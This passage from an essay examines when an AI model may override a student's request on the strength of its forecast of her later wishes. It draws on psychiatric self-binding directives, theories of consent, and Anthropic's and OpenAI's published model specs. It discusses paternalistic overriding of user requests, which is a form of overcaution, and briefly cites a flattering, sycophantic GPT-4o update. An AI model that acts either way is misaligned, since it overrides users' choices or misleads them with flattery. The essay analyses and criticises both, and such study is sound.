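If the assistant writes the student's assignment without comment, it treats her request as a full account of what she wants. That is reasonable if she knows about the exam and plans to study for it later. A warning helps if she hasn't thought about the exam. It gives her a fact and leaves the choice to her, like a shout to the man approaching the unsafe bridge. But a student who gets the same warning every week will soon stop reading it.

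An assistant can ask a question to distinguish between students whose requests look identical. Suppose 100 students ask for the same assignment, and 70 of them face an exam and would later wish they had been coached, while the other 30 have no exam and would only resent coaching. Writing every assignment would give 70 students the wrong help by their own later judgment, and coaching everyone would do the same to 30. If the assistant asks whether there is an exam and nine in ten students answer accurately, it gives only 10 the wrong help.

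Students may not answer accurately for long, though. Once they notice that mentioning an exam leads to three hours of coaching, some will say there isn't one. Offering both kinds of help avoids this, because the student loses nothing by telling the truth. The wording still matters, as it did for Sunstein's patient Thomas, since "I can finish this now" and "I can do this for you, but you won't learn it" describe the same offer. The assistant can also help in stages. It could write the assignment tonight and go through the problems with her on Saturday, setting aside the university's rules about whose work she hands in. The two verdicts conflict partly because of the deadline, and this would satisfy both.

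The assistant's forecast overrides what she says only when the assistant coaches her against her request. A forecast that passes Howard's comparison test gives the assistant a good reason to mention the exam, but it doesn't entitle the assistant to make the decision for her.

### Directives for a later illness

People can also settle such a conflict before it arises. Some psychiatric patients whose illness comes in episodes write a self-binding directive, also called a Ulysses contract. While she is well, a woman with bipolar disorder might write that if she stops sleeping and starts giving away her savings, doctors should admit and treat her even if she refuses. Unlike the many advance directives that apply when a patient can't express any wish, this one applies when she will express the opposite wish. Doctors who follow it are acting on her own instruction, so they don't need to predict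 that she will thank them.

In a British survey of people with bipolar disorder, published by Tania Gergel and colleagues in 2021, about four in five of those who explained their views supported such directives. Most supporters said that illness distorts their thinking. But respondents were giving their opinions of the idea, and people who favor a directive while well might judge it differently after doctors have used it to detain them.

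It is also unclear why the earlier instruction should prevail over the later refusal. *Binding the Self* (2023) proposes that the instruction should prevail only if it better expresses the values the person still has at the later time. A manic woman may still care about her family's security, in which case her directive expresses her values better than her refusal does. Parfit's Russian nobleman has apparently given up the socialist ideals behind his document, so on this account he had no authority to bind himself.

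Sun goes further and argues that consent to what others do to one's body is always valid only until the person withdraws it. One of Sun's two arguments is that people need to know more before they agree to something they can't undo, just as a shopper checks a sweater more carefully if the store doesn't take returns. Jessica could learn all she needs to know about the canyon swing from videos and still not know how she would feel at the edge. Sun compares her to someone who agrees to wear a particular dress, unaltered, to a gala a year away, and who may know everything about the dress but not whether she will be pregnant by then.

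This argument seems weaker for psychiatric patients than for Jessica. A woman who has had four manic episodes knows a lot about what she is like during them, and may have written the directive for that reason.

Sun's other argument doesn't depend on what the patient knows. Philosophers usually explain the power to consent by autonomy, which gives priority to what a person wants when she is calm. Sun thinks this power also protects bodily integrity, which concerns how a person experiences her body at a given moment. A terrified patient experiences an assault on her body whether or not she can reason well. In Sun's view, a person has no authority to deny her future self the ability to resist such an assault.

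Doctors may be right to treat this patient and still have wronged her in a way that makes an apology appropriate, as with the suicidal woman in Sun's example. Her directive would help show what she values, but she would still have a complaint against them.

### "Do not give me the answer even if I ask"

Suppose the student gives her assistant this instruction in September and asks for a finished assignment one night in October. Like the patient, she foresaw that she would change her mind and asked for help sticking to her first decision. If the assistant coaches her, it is no longer relying on its own forecast. The coaching may not be paternalistic, since Gerald Dworkin's definition covers only acts the person has not consented to.

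The student's case also differs greatly from the psychiatric one. She is tired and annoyed, not psychotic, so her October request comes from someone in a fit state of mind. But nobody is holding her down, so Sun's argument about bodily consent doesn't extend to her case. A psychiatric directive can also describe the symptoms that should trigger it, whereas her one sentence leaves a lot unspecified, and she may not have meant it to apply when she has flu and eight hours left.

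Sun considers the objection that if consent is always revocable, people can't ask to be pushed into doing what they want to do but can't make themselves do. One of Sun's replies is that leaving other people to carry out one's decisions is in some way undesirable. Jessica really wants to jump, not to be pushed. This reply applies less to coaching than to Clayton's push, because the student still has to work through the problems herself.

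Sun also suggests that people may be allowed to hold themselves to earlier decisions even when others may not hold them to those decisions. It isn't obvious which of these is happening when an assistant enforces a decision. If the student sets a lock that opens after an hour whatever she types, she is using a tool to hold herself to her decision, as she would by putting her phone in a timed safe. If the assistant reads her messages and judges whether she really means them, it is acting more like Clayton.

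OpenAI has a rule for a similar case in its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses a user who has told the model not to let him order sweets on impulse. If he later asks for a lava cake, the model should check with him first. If he says he wants it anyway, the model should order it, because a later instruction overrides an earlier one of equal authority. *Promises and Consent* (Heir, 2025) describes a similar duty to check for much more serious acts, such as sex, where the other party ought to confirm that earlier consent still stands.

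Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's rule is a valid option but that users should be able to bind themselves more tightly, at least by making an instruction considerably harder to override. This criticism is fair, because the student gave her instruction knowing what she would type at midnight, and a check she can dismiss with one more sentence won't stop her for long. But an instruction she could never override would be worse if she fell ill or dropped the course. She could choose in September how hard it should be to override, as gamblers do when they shut themselves out of a betting account. A delay of an hour or two seems about right for coursework, since most bad moods would pass in that time but a real change of plan would not.

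### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Most users never leave a standing instruction, so developers also need a default policy. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training, covers the student's situation quite directly. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to encourage people to rely on it when this isn't in their genuine interest. It considers reliance acceptable if the person "would endorse on reflection" relying on Claude in that way. Someone who asks for a piece of code, for example, may not want to learn how to write it. Anthropic treats the situation differently if the person has said she wants to improve her own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it is bad for her.

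By this standard, Claude should not simply write answers all term for a student who has said she wants to understand statistics. But Anthropic also wants Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can voice its concerns but should still try to fix it that way. For the assignment, this approach favors doing as asked and adding a warning. Anthropic leaves Claude to balance the two considerations and tells it to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

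Anthropic hopes people will approve of Claude's help both at the time and later. It wants them to leave a conversation "feeling better off" and to feel in general that Claude has been good for their lives. The coached student doesn't leave feeling better off, so Anthropic can't get both kinds of approval from her.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model aiming for immediate approval fails people in situations they didn't anticipate. It also warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its judgment for theirs and risks paternalism.

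OpenAI wants the model to consider how a user might respond to relevant information or time to think. For instance, she might regret sending an angry email, or see that a harder choice better serves her deeper commitments. The model can raise such points and help her reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what she might decide as a decision she has already made. This guidance comes close to rejecting the use of forecasts to override people, but it allows an assistant to use them to decide what to mention.

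The revised Spec also covers flattery. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that users may explicitly ask for answers from a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want this because it thinks they would like to hear it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who once called himself a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. The model should give him the arguments on both sides, even though a slanted summary might please him more.

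These documents describe the companies' aims. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) cites the withdrawn GPT-4o update as an earlier example of a gap between aims and behavior.

### Endorsement on reflection

What a person would endorse on reflection is different from what she will later endorse. The student gives her later verdict in December, whereas her endorsement on reflection is the judgment she *would* make if she thought the matter through, which she may never do.

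The two verdicts can differ in either direction. After a term of being given written answers, the contented student approves of the help in December. She might not approve if she thought carefully about how she had lost interest in a subject she had wanted to understand. A student who accepts coaching, catches flu and fails the exam may be furious with the assistant in December, but with more thought she might agree that coaching had been the sensible choice.

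The hypothetical standard looks better in both cases, since it disregards bad luck and gives less weight to approval that the help itself produced. But nobody can observe what a student would endorse on reflection. A developer that relies on students' actual later verdicts can ask them and find out that it was wrong, while one that relies on the hypothetical standard can dismiss any complaint by saying that the student hasn't reflected enough. Someone also has to decide how much reflection is enough, and whether it should start from the student's values in September or in December.

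An assistant can reduce this problem by asking the student to reflect now. It might tell her that the exam will require her to choose tests unaided, and ask whether she still wants the finished assignment. Her answer would be a real judgment that the assistant can follow, still made at the time but better informed. This helps only if the assistant accepts an answer it didn't predict. If it keeps raising the exam until she gives in, it ends up coaching her against her request.

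### Company interests, scale and privacy

An assistant's forecast depends on choices its developer made in training, and the developer has money at stake. Anthropic describes Claude as central to its commercial success. OpenAI's 2025 *Model Spec*, since replaced, listed protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm among its goals. A critic could reasonably suspect that an assistant's forecast of "what you would want on reflection" will often match what suits the company.

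Doing whatever users ask doesn't remove this conflict of interest, because a company can also profit by writing every assignment and keeping its subscribers happy. Publishing the rules helps somewhat. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it wants people to be able to understand and criticize its approach, and critics could compare the flattering GPT-4o with the company's own standards. But the student can't learn from a published rule what an assistant has assumed about her. Stating those assumptions would protect her more. Infobae describes an example from the revised Spec in which the model helps someone compare job offers. The model may use priorities they mentioned before, such as predictable hours, as long as it shows those assumptions and lets them make corrections.

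Scale makes mistaken forecasts more serious. A tutor who misjudges one student in ten will annoy a few people a year. If an assistant with the same error rate coached a million students against their requests, 100,000 would get coaching they never come to appreciate. The errors would probably also fall on the same kinds of students, such as those whose courses have no exam, because one model tends to treat similar requests alike.

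A single rule is easier to test and correct than the habits of thousands of tutors, but it can do a lot of damage before anyone corrects it, so developers should prefer rules whose mistakes do little harm. Asking all million students a question that takes ten seconds to answer would use about 2,800 hours of their time. Giving 100,000 students three hours of unwanted coaching would use 300,000 hours, minus whatever time they saved by giving up early.

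Developers could make forecasts more accurate by asking students in December how the help turned out, and training on hindsight feedback requires something similar. But the company would have to keep a record of what each student asked for and a way to reach them months later. Some people wouldn't want a record of the times they asked for a finished assignment, and many more wouldn't want one of their questions about a marriage or an illness.

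The students who reply may also be unrepresentative. Suppose 600 of 1,000 coached students are thankful and 400 resentful, and 30% of the thankful ones answer the survey but only 10% of the resentful ones. The company would receive 180 favorable answers and 40 unfavorable, and conclude that 82% of students are thankful when the true figure is 60%.

A company can limit both problems by asking for permission in September, contacting a small random sample and working hard to reach everyone in it. It can also report how the result would change if everyone who didn't answer had been resentful. None of this helps much with students who refuse permission because they already distrust the company.

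Asking the student at the time of the request requires less stored information, but it raises its own privacy problem when the assistant already knows something she hasn't told it. Mowshowitz quotes an example from the Spec in which a user asks the model to order pad thai, and an old order confirmation in his email mentions a severe peanut allergy. OpenAI wants the model to tell him what it noticed and ask whether to add a note to the order, rather than ignore the allergy or add the note without telling him. Similarly, an assistant that finds a statistics exam in the student's calendar could tell her so and ask whether she would like coaching, instead of quietly deciding to coach her.
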